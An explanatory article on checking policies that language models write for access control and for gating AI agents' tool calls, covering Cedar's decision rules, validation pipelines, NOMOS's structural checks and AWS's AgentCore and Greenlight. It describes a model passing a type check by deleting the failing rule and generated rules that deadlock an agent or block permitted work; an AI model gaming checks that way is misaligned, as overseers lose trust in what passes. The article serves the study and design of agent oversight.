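# Validating machine-generated policies with human review, automated tests and formal verification

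## What is a machine-generated policy, and what would make one correct?

In computing, a policy is a set of rules that a program applies to decide whether to allow or deny a request. The request may come from an employee trying to open a record, or from an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) trying to send a payment. People used to write these rules by hand, in specialised languages that few of them knew well. Language models now write many of them from instructions in plain English, and those are machine-generated policies. "Policy" can also mean a government's plans or the learned behaviour of a reinforcement-learning system, but those meanings are unrelated.

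The program that applies the rules does not check whether they make sense. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into gates on an agent's actions, and notes that an enforcement layer without judgment "will execute these defects exactly as written". Somebody therefore has to find the defects before the rules are enforced, and that requires an idea of what a correct policy would be.

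### What language models now write

Access-control rules, the oldest kind of policy, set who may do what to which file or record. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track once it is out, and the app refuses everything else. A language model turned these requirements into four rules in Cedar, an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose designers made it simple enough for programs to analyse mathematically.

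Policies that limit an agent's tool calls are written in much the same way, but the requests for permission now come from software. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of a sentence that allows a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. The service converts the sentence into a Cedar rule that names the user, the tool and the condition on the amount. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway then intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and checks it against the rules before the tool runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) derives Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the organisation's written policies. In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a new policy for every task before the agent starts work, which presumably leaves little time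 for a person to read it.

The third kind consists of checkable rules that a model extracts from laws, standards and handbooks. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) ran four such documents through a pipeline of language models and fixed checks, and obtained between 51 and 140 distinct rules from each. Each rule has fields for whom it binds, its conditions and exceptions, and the evidence that would show compliance. One rule, from the American health-privacy regulation HIPAA, bars the use of genetic health information in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price). Datla and colleagues used it to check an AI assistant's answers, so the "request" here is an answer awaiting release.

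Not all governance prose can be converted this way. The pipeline marked 86% of the HIPAA rules as testable, but only 33% of those from the EU's AI Act. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) attempts a similar conversion on a single article of the EU's data-protection law, with legal experts checking the model's drafts. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a commercial service that extracts formal rules from HR handbooks and compliance manuals, then checks a language model's answers against them.

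### How a policy engine decides

The program that applies a policy is a policy engine. Cedar's is a good one to learn from because its rules of decision are few and public. According to Cedar's guide *How Cedar authorization works*, every request has four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action is done to) and a context (further facts, such as the amount of a payment). Every rule either permits or forbids. A rule also has a scope, which limits the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it may have conditions. The engine evaluates each rule against the request and combines the results:

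1. If any forbid rule applies, the answer is deny.
2. If no forbid rule applies and at least one permit rule does, the answer is allow.
3. If no rule applies at all, the answer is deny.

In the guide's worked example, Jane asks to view a photo. One rule permits Jane to do anything with that photo. Another forbids everyone except the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin, so both rules apply, and the engine denies the request.

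Engineers call the first step "forbid overrides permit" and the third "deny by default". Together they make a policy easier to read, because no permit rule can cancel a forbid rule and only a permit rule can grant access. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS used automated reasoning to prove all three properties for Cedar's engine, and its older access-management service, IAM, has them too. Permit rules are alternatives, so a request needs to satisfy only one of them, however strict the others are.

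When Cedar's engine cannot evaluate a rule, for example because the data it needs has the wrong type, it skips the rule and reports the error alongside its decision. The designers considered denying the request instead, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones could make an application refuse everyone.

All of this applies only to requests that reach the engine. In security research, "complete mediation" is the principle that every request must pass through the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts it among the conditions on which any guarantee about an agent depends.

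The decision procedure also gives a policy an exact meaning. Its permit set is the set of all requests that it allows:

permit set of P = { r : some permit rule of P applies to r, and no forbid rule of P applies to r }

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives essentially the same definition for AWS's access policies. Two policies are equivalent if their permit sets are equal, even if their wording is quite different, and changing a single character can change the permit set. The permit set has to be right, but it is usually far too large to list or read, because it contains every allowed combination of person, action, object and circumstance. Inspecting the rules one at a time doesn't help much either because, as Vatsa, Shome and colleagues point out, rules that each look reasonable can combine to allow or deny requests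 that no author intended.

### From principle to policy

Right by what standard? Four things have to agree, and they differ in how precise they are.

The *principle* is the purpose the policy is meant to serve, whether or not anyone has written it down in full. A *requirement* is a sentence in ordinary language about what the policy should allow or deny. The *target* is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the policy must allow and must deny. The *policy* is the set of rules that the engine runs.

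In the album example the principle is presumably that the people who made the music can work with it and that nothing leaks early. "No one may download a track that is under embargo" is a requirement. The target in Vatsa and colleagues' system consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, such as downloads by members of the album's band of tracks that are not under embargo. A ceiling marks the most that it may allow: downloads by band members or the producer, again without an embargo. If L is everything inside some floor and U everything inside the ceilings, the policy meets the target when

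L ⊆ permit set ⊆ U

The policy may either allow or deny requests that are in U but not in L, because the requirements leave them open. When the requirements list every permitted case, as they do for the album, L and U are equal, so the requirements determine every decision.

Mistakes can enter at each step from principle to policy. Whoever writes the requirements may leave out part of the principle because it seemed too obvious to state or because they didn't think of the case. The problem in turning a requirement into a target is that ordinary sentences are vaguer than they look. AWS warns its users against writing "when the amount is reasonable" and suggests "when the amount is less than $10,000". The second is easier to check, but somebody had to choose the figure, because the first didn't contain one. The last step, from target to policy, is closer to ordinary programming and produces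 programming mistakes.

This is why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the policy matches the target. Both are formal objects, so for a language like Cedar a computer can often determine whether they match. Validation means checking whether the policy serves the principle. Computation can't determine this, because the principle is not a formal object and may not even be written down. (Cedar's "validator" checks a policy's form and vocabulary, so it does neither.) Vatsa and colleagues say explicitly that their system guarantees only that a policy matches the target. A policy that passes matches the organisation's intent "only to the extent that the plan does", where the plan is their formal statement of the target.

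Another option is to skip the target and compare the policy directly with the English. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this as the natural criterion of correctness, meaning that the text and the formal policy should give the same decision in every situation that can arise. The paper says no one can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous and any automatic judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong, and it treats the matter as an open research problem.

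### Two ways to be wrong

Let A be the permit set and S the set of requests that should be allowed. A policy can then err in two ways:

- It is over-permissive on the requests in A \ S, those it allows and should deny.
- It is over-restrictive on the requests in S \ A, those it denies and should allow.

The policy is correct when both differences are empty, that is, when A = S. One policy can easily make both errors on different requests. Either error is trivial to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a policy that denies every request is useless, but it is never over-permissive.

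The contents of S depend on the level of comparison. For validation, S contains whatever the principle would allow. For verification, the target defines S. Where the target leaves some requests open, the two errors become A \ U and L \ A.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example that shows both kinds of error. A company's finance managers may make payments only during business hours, and the invoice must already be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. The correct rule requires business hours in every case, together with either an approved invoice or the corporate network. A natural mistake is to write two permit rules, one for approved invoices during business hours and one for requests from the corporate network. A request needs to satisfy only one permit rule, so a manager on the corporate network could make a payment at midnight. That request is in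 A \ S, because the network exception was meant to remove only the invoice condition but removed the hours condition as well. A policy that omitted the exception would refuse a manager who is on the network at noon with an unapproved invoice, a request in S \ A.

### A refund policy

The following example is constructed, and no real company's rules lie behind it. An online shop lets its employees issue refunds through an AI agent. Its principle is that refunds go to customers whose orders went wrong, and that no junior employee can hand out large sums alone. The shop has written down four requirements:

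- Support staff may refund up to $200.
- Managers may refund any amount.
- Nobody may refund their own order.
- No refund after 90 days.

To issue a refund, the agent calls a refund tool, which takes only an order number and an amount. A language model has read the requirements and produced this policy:

- Permit support staff to issue a refund when the amount is under 200.
- Permit managers to issue a refund.
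- Forbid support staff from refunding their own order.
- Forbid a refund when the field `order_age` exceeds 90.

Nobody has written a target yet. The policy has four rules in the same order as the four requirements, and a busy reader might well approve it for that reason.

### Why plausible text is weak evidence

That reader would be relying on the policy's resemblance to the requirements, which language models are very good at producing. Zhou and colleagues gave 375 access-control scenarios to two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with one attempt at each scenario and no feedback. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 98% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. Yet only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check in the formal plan that came with the scenario.

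A policy fails if it fails any check in its plan, and plans average between seven and eight checks. The models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks. The plans are also machine-generated, and people reviewed only a sample of them, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Models did better on an easier test, in which Vatsa, Shome and colleagues compared generated policies with reference policies that a deterministic compiler had produced from structured specifications. A smaller model, GPT-6-Luna, matched the reference exactly in 132 of 200 cases. The whole-policy success rates in the two tests are not comparable because the scenarios and standards differ. But even in the easier test, about a third of the policies allowed or denied something they should not have, and all of those policies looked finished.

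A fluent explanation from the model also gives little reassurance. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers asked models to explain 587 real AWS policies, and then to rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Among the reasoning models, explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were over 90% similar by an automatic measure, but the share of rebuilt policies equivalent to the original ranged from 36% to 94%, depending on the model. When asked whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests, half of which it allowed, the same models were right only 59% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These models could describe a policy fluently without reliably predicting what it would allow, though they date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better.

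Errors of this sort are also easy to miss. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues contrast them with memory bugs, which can crash a program and so be noticed even by someone who doesn't know what the program is for. When one user reads another's record, the program doesn't crash, and whether the access is a defect depends on what the policy was supposed to allow. A security engineer interviewed in SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift* describes the same problem in practice, with generated policies that compile, look right and grant the wrong access.

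Checking therefore has to cover the permit set as well as the wording, and several methods attempt this. Static checks examine the text and structure of the rules without running them. Replay runs past requests through the new policy to see which decisions would change. Tests compare the policy's decisions on chosen requests with the expected ones, while formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible request. People or a second language model can also read the rules and judge whether they match what the organisation meant.

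## How does a validation pipeline fit together?

A validation pipeline puts checks in sequence and determines where a policy goes if it fails one. Engineers usually run the fast, inexpensive checks first. A parser can find a missing bracket in milliseconds, so lawyers don't need to review a policy that the engine can't load. Deciding where to send a failed policy gets less attention than ordering the checks, but it matters because a mistake is often detected at a different stage from the one where it was introduced.

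A full pipeline has roughly the following stages, though most real designs leave some of them out.

| Stage | What it passes on | Where a failure goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding in a schema | A list of the users, actions and data fields that exist | Whoever maintains the tools and the data |
| Generation | A draft policy | Whoever wrote the requirement, to reword it |
| Parsing and type checking | A draft that the engine can load | The model, with the error message |
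| Tests | The draft and its results on chosen requests | The model, or whoever supplied the expected answers |
| Formal analysis | The draft and the properties proved of it | The model or the author, with a counterexample (a request that breaks the property) if there is one |
| Approval | A version that somebody has accepted responsibility for | The author of the requirements |
| Log-only trial | A record of what the policy would have decided | The approver |
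| Enforcement | Live decisions, logs and complaints | The operators, who may restore the old version |
| Revision | A changed requirement or rule, which goes through the stages again | The previous version stays in force |

### Where should a failed policy go?

The online shop's refund policy would fail early, at type checking. This step checks the policy against a schema, which lists everything a policy may refer to and the type of each item, such as number or text. For an AI agent, a program can build the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The shop's refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, so a schema built from it contains no `order_age`, and type checking rejects the rule about 90 days. Without that check, Cedar's engine would skip the rule at run time and allow refunds on orders from last year.

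Most pipelines send a type error back to the model with the error message. But the model can remove the error by deleting the rule, and the shorter policy will then pass. To fix the error properly, whoever runs the shop's systems needs to supply the engine with the order date. The model can't fix missing data by redrafting the policy, so a pipeline shouldn't return every failure to it.

### From prose to code, with tests

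Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, built a pipeline that asks a person for some missing information. It converts sentences about access into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. A language model first decides whether a sentence is an access rule and splits compound sentences. For example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules. The pipeline then extracts six components from each rule: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. The next stage compares these with the organisation's list of valid values. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the pipeline stops and tells the administrator what is missing.

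The model writes Rego code from the six components, and the code denies requests by default. A linter, which checks for poor style and likely mistakes, sends the problems it finds back to the model for a rewrite. Then a compiler checks that the engine can load the code, and a test generator produces requests to test the code with. Test failures don't yet go back to the model automatically, but Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list this as future work.

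The pipeline processed 485 statements that an earlier tool had classified as access rules. It accepted 389 and filtered out the other 96 as too ambiguous or as lacking a clear intention to grant or refuse access. Of the accepted statements, 371 compiled, which gives the 95.3% compile rate in the paper's abstract, or 76% of the original 485. Filtering out the 96 statements may often have been right, but an organisation would still have to deal with them.

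A positive test sends a request that the policy should allow, and a negative test sends one that it should deny. When a language model generated the tests, 82.2% of the compiled policies passed the positive ones and 98.9% passed the negative ones. When a fixed set of rules generated them, the figures were 62.1% and 97.1%. The high negative scores are weak evidence that the policies are correct, since a deny-by-default policy whose only permit rule is broken denies every request and so passes every negative test.

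The positive scores are more informative, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures on the test generators, which struggle with nested conditions, outside constants and times of day. The 20-point gap between the two generators fits that explanation, if both ran on the same policies. But the gap could also arise because tests written by a model share more of the policy's misreadings. The policy and its tests come from the same six components, so a condition that the model overlooked during extraction will be absent from both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two.

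### Adding a critic that judges meaning

The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* uses a second model in place of Prose2Policy's generated tests. The generator receives the written instructions and policies, along with a schema that a program builds from the tool definitions. Two critics then check the Cedar rules it writes.

The "hard critic" consists of Cedar's own tools, which check the syntax, compare the rules with the schema, and look for rules that conflict or have no real effect. A draft that fails goes back with the error messages, up to three times. The "soft critic" consists of two language-model steps, a judge and then a verifier, that use a rubric to assess whether the rules reflect the original instructions. Only the soft critic assesses meaning, and no tool can prove its verdicts correct.

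It is unclear whether the soft critic can stop a policy. In the paper's diagram, the loop ends when a policy passes both critics, but in the text it ends when the policy reaches a quality threshold in the hard critic's step. If the text is right, a well-formed policy that doesn't match its instructions could go straight to enforcement. The design has no human approval stage to catch it, though the paper notes that Cedar rules are readable, so security engineers can audit them. In the one published evaluation, the generated rules covered more of a written medical policy than an earlier hand-coded set did.

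### Turning governance documents into rules

Policy→Tests, or P2T, the pipeline that Datla and colleagues ran on laws and standards, starts further back. Its input is a whole document, so it has to find the rules before it can formalise them. It works in six steps:

1. A program cuts the document into passages. Paragraphs worked better than single sentences, which lost their qualifiers, and better than overlapping windows, which produced duplicates.
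2. An optional filter keeps the passages that look like obligations, prohibitions or exceptions.
3. A language model turns each passage into rules with fixed fields. A second model judges them and a third repairs the ones with problems.
4. Another pass merges duplicates.
5. A model marks which rules somebody could test.
6. For some of the testable rules, a model writes example prompts that should pass and others meant to provoke a violation.

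Step 3 also has three optional checks. An evidence gate requires suitable entries in the rule's evidence fields, so that someone can later verify compliance. A solver looks for pairs of rules where one requires what the other forbids. A third check rewords the source passage slightly to see whether the extracted rule changes. Every rule keeps a reference to its source passage, which makes later review much easier. Datla and colleagues acknowledge that the gate, the solver and the merging step do not address ambiguity. The recurring mistakes were dropped qualifiers, rules assigned to the wrong party when the key words were in another clause, and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall".

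To evaluate the rules, the team had two people annotate each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. P2T produced at least one rule for 55% of the passages the annotators had marked as containing a rule in the EU's AI Act, and for 71% to 76% in the other three documents. The contents of the rules matched less well, with an average similarity between the pipeline's fields and the human ones of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract describes the rules as closely matching strong human baselines, which is fair for finding the passages but hard to defend for filling in the fields. Some of the shortfall may come from real ambiguity in the documents, since the annotators agreed less about whom a rule binds than about whether a passage contained one.

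The repair step had mixed effects. With GPT-5-mini as the extractor, adding the judge and the repair model raised field similarity from 0.36 to 0.39 and left the share of passages covered almost unchanged. With the older GPT-4o-mini, field similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.29, but coverage fell from 89% to 80%. The rules improved on average, but some passages lost theirs altogether. Deleting the shop's 90-day rule could likewise raise the average score of its policy while leaving a passage uncovered.

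Datla and colleagues also attached three of the HIPAA rules to an AI assistant as guardrails. Across 60 prompts, most designed to provoke a violation, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. A language model scored each answer against a description of the rule, so the result shows that the guardrails enforced the extracted rules, but not whether those rules state HIPAA correctly.

### What AWS documents and what it advertises

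Two commercial designs come from AWS. The older one, AgentCore Policy, controls agents' tool calls. It entered preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and has since left preview.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes checks at two points, the first while an administrator is writing a policy. A model translates the administrator's sentence into Cedar, and a validator compares the result with a schema built from the tool descriptions. Cedar Analysis then turns the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, when the author meant either. The errors are then used to correct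 the translation.

The second point comes when the administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and the analysis then covers the whole set. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each rule is valid, but together they block every refund the first was meant to permit. The attachment fails, and the author receives a description of the problem. It makes sense to send this kind of failure to a person, because the rules themselves don't determine which one should be changed.

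These checks are useful and AWS describes them clearly, but it is vaguer about the results. AWS states that the feedback loop "significantly improves the accuracy" of generated policies but gives no figure. It also says in the product's user guide that the feature makes it possible to verify that policies match the author's requirements, but doesn't explain how. Suppose an administrator asks for a $500 refund limit and the model writes $5,000. The policy would pass all the documented checks because every field exists, the rule allows some refunds and denies others, and it causes no conflicts.

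In *Prove it part 3*, an AWS guide for startups, Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) promise to take readers from a compliance document to production verification in 30 minutes. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes to write out a single rule, so half an hour would cover about five rules. Thirty minutes is plausible for setting up the software, but it leaves very little time for comparing the rules with the document.

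The newer service, AWS Greenlight, went into preview in December 2026. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its workflow. A team chooses the tools and network destinations that an agent may reach, and Greenlight blocks the rest by default. The team also selects source material, which can include procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and any path to resources outside the approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block. Approved policies then go to an AgentCore gateway or to an open-source sandbox for agents. The team can later supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight uses them to propose updates, which also need approval.

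In AgentCore Policy, the administrator states the rule and the model translates it. Greenlight's model also helps decide what the rules should be, which gives the approver more to do. Drafting rules from logs is risky because whatever the agent happened to do last month may become the standard.

Greenlight also differs from Cedar in how it handles sequences of tool calls, according to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). Greenlight's solver works through the possible orders of calls, and its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Cedar decides each request without reference to earlier ones, which makes it awkward to require, say, an identity check before a payment. Dickson also credits AWS with documenting the limits of Greenlight's analysis. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so the proof doesn't cover an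 identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. A check on one gateway doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one, and the analysis is inconclusive for some questions.

AWS's sales pitch is bolder. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at the launch that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The arithmetic is roughly right (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.37) if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. But the calculation concerns mistakes by the agent. An engine that applies fixed rules removes that randomness, though a wrong rule will be wrong on every call it covers. Garman was more cautious with AWS's resellers and consultants. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners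 A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told them customers need their help, especially their knowledge of the customer's business.

### Approving the policy or approving the target

In Greenlight, a person approves the drafted policy near the end of the pipeline. This lets the approver see the exact rules the engine will run, but they have to work out what those rules allow. They also have to read the policy again after every redraft.

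The alternative is to approve the requirements before any policy exists. A system such as AutoCedar, which checks policies against floors and ceilings, makes this possible. The shop's manager would agree to a requirement such as "no refund may go through on an order more than 90 days old", and a program would check each draft against it. The model could redraft the policy twenty times without needing new approval from the manager, as long as the requirement stayed the same. This would also solve the deletion problem, because a draft without the 90-day rule would violate the requirement.

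Approving the target first seems the better default for policies that change often, but it shifts the risk to the target. If the target contains a mistake, a policy can be proved to meet it and still be wrong. Somebody also has to translate the manager's sentence into formal terms, and if a model does that, the manager may be no better at reading the result than at reading Cedar. Concrete policies also prompt second thoughts that abstract statements may not. A manager who sees a list of refunds that would have gone through last month may remember a requirement that nobody wrote down. So there is a case for reviewing the target in full and then looking quickly at actual decisions.

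AWS has tried to make formal rules easier to review in its separate service for checking a language model's answers. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), reviewers can now use references to the original text when they read the generated rules. This should help them notice a misread passage, but it helps less when a passage produced no rule, because there is no reference to follow. P2T's coverage figures suggest that such omissions are common.

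### Running a policy without enforcing it

After someone approves a policy, a cautious team will still try it in log-only mode, where the engine evaluates every live request and records its decision without enforcing it. SELinux, a Linux security module, has long had a "permissive" mode that works this way. If an older policy exists, it should stay in force during the trial, since otherwise nothing limits the agent. The team then needs to read only the cases where the two policies lead to different decisions.

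A trial brings in requests that no test author thought of, and it is especially good at exposing over-restrictive rules. If the shop's policy would refuse a legitimate refund, the log shows a denial, and denials are usually few enough to read. A wrongly allowed refund is harder to spot because it is logged among thousands of other approvals. Over-restrictive rules matter in practice because, according to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, developers who find a policy too narrow may switch the protection off entirely.

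The length of a trial should depend on the error rate it needs to rule out. If n independent requests produce no wrong decisions, a standard statistical rule puts the true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean requests, the policy could still be wrong about once in a thousand. This bound assumes that someone would have recognised a wrong decision and that future requests will resemble those in the trial. The second assumption fails if an attacker sends the requests, or if the trial ran in June and the policy is then used during the January sales.

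When a policy engine denies an agent's call, the agent often tries something else. In log-only mode the call succeeds, so the agent's later actions follow from a call that enforcement would have blocked. The first denial recorded in a task is therefore good evidence of how the policy would behave, but later ones are less reliable.

### Spending more on what matters more

Organisations cannot give every rule a formal target, a long trial and a careful human reading, so they usually tier the checks by risk. Parsing, type checking and linting run on every rule because they take almost no time or effort. The more demanding checks go to the rules that could do the most damage. In the refund policy, the managers' rule would deserve more attention than the rule for support staff, since the managers' rule sets no limit on the amount.

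A team can also choose which changes need human review by checking whether they make a policy more or less permissive. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The added condition loosens the rule, although it looks like a tightening, because an order for 73 limited-edition units now gets a discount that the old rule refused. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as more permissive. A pipeline could let equivalent versions through automatically and send anything more permissive to a person. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies formal methods to a similar problem, changes in the permissions of long-running agents, where there are too many requests for ordinary review.

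In a tiered pipeline, the thorough check can catch only the faults that are routed to it. Of the serious faults that survive the quick checks, let r be the share routed to the thorough check and d the share of those that it catches. The thorough check then catches r × d of the faults. If r is 0.8 and d is 0.9, it catches 72%, and even a perfect check would catch only 80%. Routing quality therefore matters as much as review quality, but the routing is usually a quick judgment by a program or a model. Rating rules one at a time also misses dangers that arise only when several harmless-looking permissions combine.

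P2T shows the trade-off on a small scale. Its optional filter discards unpromising passages before they reach the costlier model. Datla and colleagues warn that this saves money but can lose obligations that lack the usual signal words. Each rule also has a severity rating of low, medium or high, which would be a natural basis for routing, but the steps they describe don't use it for that.

None of the five designs has evidence that routing rules by risk works. The evaluations of Prose2Policy, P2T and the two-critic pipeline do not compare it with treating every rule the same way, and AWS's account of AgentCore Policy includes no such comparison. Cost is still a strong argument for routing by risk. For all five designs, the number of serious faults missed in the low-risk tier is unknown. A team that adopts this approach could estimate it by also sending a random sample of low-risk rules through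 the expensive checks.

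## What can be caught by inspecting rules and replaying past activity?

Static checks and replay can find many faulty rules before anyone writes a test or proof. Static checks are older than language models. *SELint* (2016) describes a tool that searches Android's access-control policies for rules that have no effect. For example, one rule might give a label to every file that a program creates in a certain folder. This rule has no effect unless two other rules let the program write to the folder and create files with that label, so the tool looks for all three.

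*NOMOS* is an especially useful source on rules written by language models because it counts the faults in those rules. It tests a compiler on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The compiler is private, but the checking procedure and every rule that the system enforced are public.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

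A NOMOS rule consists of a condition, the tools it restricts and the policy sentence it came from. A forbidding rule blocks those tools while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks them until it holds. Conditions come from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has not logged in" or "the ticket is basic economy".

A person prepares the vocabulary for each domain, code to evaluate each condition, and two tables. One table lists the tools that can clear a condition and so lift the block it causes. For example, a login tool clears "the user has not logged in". The other table lists the arguments that each condition uses, which are values the agent passes to a tool, such as an order number.

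The compiler then makes four passes:

1. *Parse.* A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from the vocabulary. It does this five times because its answers vary.
3. *Resolve.* A program checks each proposed rule and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then merges duplicates and keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
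4. *Materialize.* A program writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The third needs just the proposed rule, the tool descriptions and the two tables, and it applies five main checks:

1. The condition must be in the vocabulary.
2. If only a tool can clear the condition, the domain must contain such a tool. The airline agent has no login tool, so a rule that blocked bookings until the user logged in would block them forever.
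3. A rule that requires the user's confirmation may guard only tools that change something. Otherwise a customer would have to approve a flight-status lookup.
4. A guarded tool must accept an argument that the condition reads, if it reads any.
5. A rule may not guard a tool that clears its own condition.

A rule that fails either of the first two checks is useless, so the program rejects it. The other three remove individual tools from the rule. Let T be the tools that the rule guards, R the arguments that its condition reads, and C the tools that can clear the condition. After checks 4 and 5, the rule guards only

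{ t ∈ T : (R = ∅ or R ∩ arguments(t) ≠ ∅) and t ∉ C }

If this set is empty, the program rejects the rule. Every step compares lists of names, so the whole pass takes milliseconds.

### The login rule that blocked logging in

The retail policy tells the agent to begin by authenticating the customer by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this sentence into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated.

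Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order. The agent calls the cancellation tool, and the gate blocks the call because the customer has not been authenticated. The agent then tries to look the customer up by email, and then by name and zip code, but the gate blocks both lookups for the same reason. No other tool can authenticate anyone, so the agent can never do anything for any customer.

Check 5 finds the fault because the two lookup tools appear in both T and C. The program removes them from the rule and leaves the other ten guarded, which matches the policy's intended meaning. A person comparing the original rule with its sentence might well have approved it, since the sentence puts authentication before everything else. They would notice the fault only if they asked how a customer gets authenticated.

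### How common were the faults?

*NOMOS* reports what happened to every rule that the model proposed:

| | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed rules, over five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for a lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that nothing can clear | 5 | 0 |
| Covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
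| Total with a structural fault | 29 | 7 |
| Rules finally enforced | 10 | 5 |

37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail ones had a structural fault. AWS's gateway rejects a rule with an invented tool name as soon as someone tries to create it, but that check alone would have caught none of these 36 faults, because none of the faulty proposals named a tool that doesn't exist.

The fall from 79 proposals to 10 rules was less drastic than it looks, because most of the proposals that disappeared (42 for the airline and 45 for retail) were duplicates, as expected from five readings of the same document. The faults probably repeat too. The four deadlocks in retail may be one misreading that the model made four times, so the percentages only roughly show how many different mistakes it made.

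The developers collected a fresh set of proposals and ran the third pass on it with checks switched off. With none of the checks running, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work, including the login deadlock in retail. With all of them running, no unworkable rule got through. That was almost guaranteed, because the definition of "unworkable" repeats three of the checks, so the result without checks is more informative.

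Removing one check at a time had smaller effects. Without check 4, three airline rules read arguments that their tools did not have. Without check 3, a confirmation rule covered eight lookup tools. Removing the majority vote changed the number of rules but not whether they worked.

The checks are still useful with a stronger model. The proposals above came from Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. The developers also tested a frontier model on the airline policy, and 6 of its 91 proposals tried to read an argument that the tool lacked. It also produced a rule that required authentication, although the domain had no way to authenticate anyone. That rule applied to all 14 airline tools, so it would have blocked every call the agent made. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes of this sort, but a single one can disable the agent, and the check takes almost no effort.

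### What the surviving rules achieved

The developers measured violations against a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the compiler wasn't judged by its own output. With the gate, the share of the airline agent's calls that changed something and broke at least one of these rules fell from 66.3% of such calls to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Task completion did not fall significantly in either domain.

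The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. The hand-written rules require a fresh "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rates without the gate are 36.8% and 13.6%, and the drop is still large.

Some of the remaining violations fell under clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. In retail, two such clauses accounted for 21 of the 40. The compiler extracted proposals from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in retail. Checking the existing rules cannot reveal missing ones, so someone still has to compare the finished set with the policy document.

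### The 90-day rule in the refund policy

Check 4 would also catch the fault in the online shop's 90-day rule:

- R = { `order_age` }
- arguments(refund tool) = { order number, amount }

The two sets don't overlap, so the program removes the refund tool from the rule. That leaves the rule with no tools, so the program rejects it.

Type checking would reject it too. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy on AWS's gateway can read only the tool's inputs from a call. Cedar's validator also catches misspelled names, comparisons between text and numbers, and conditions that can never be true. Its designers proved that a policy that passes cannot cause most kinds of run-time error if requests match the schema. The exceptions include missing records and sums too large for the engine to store.

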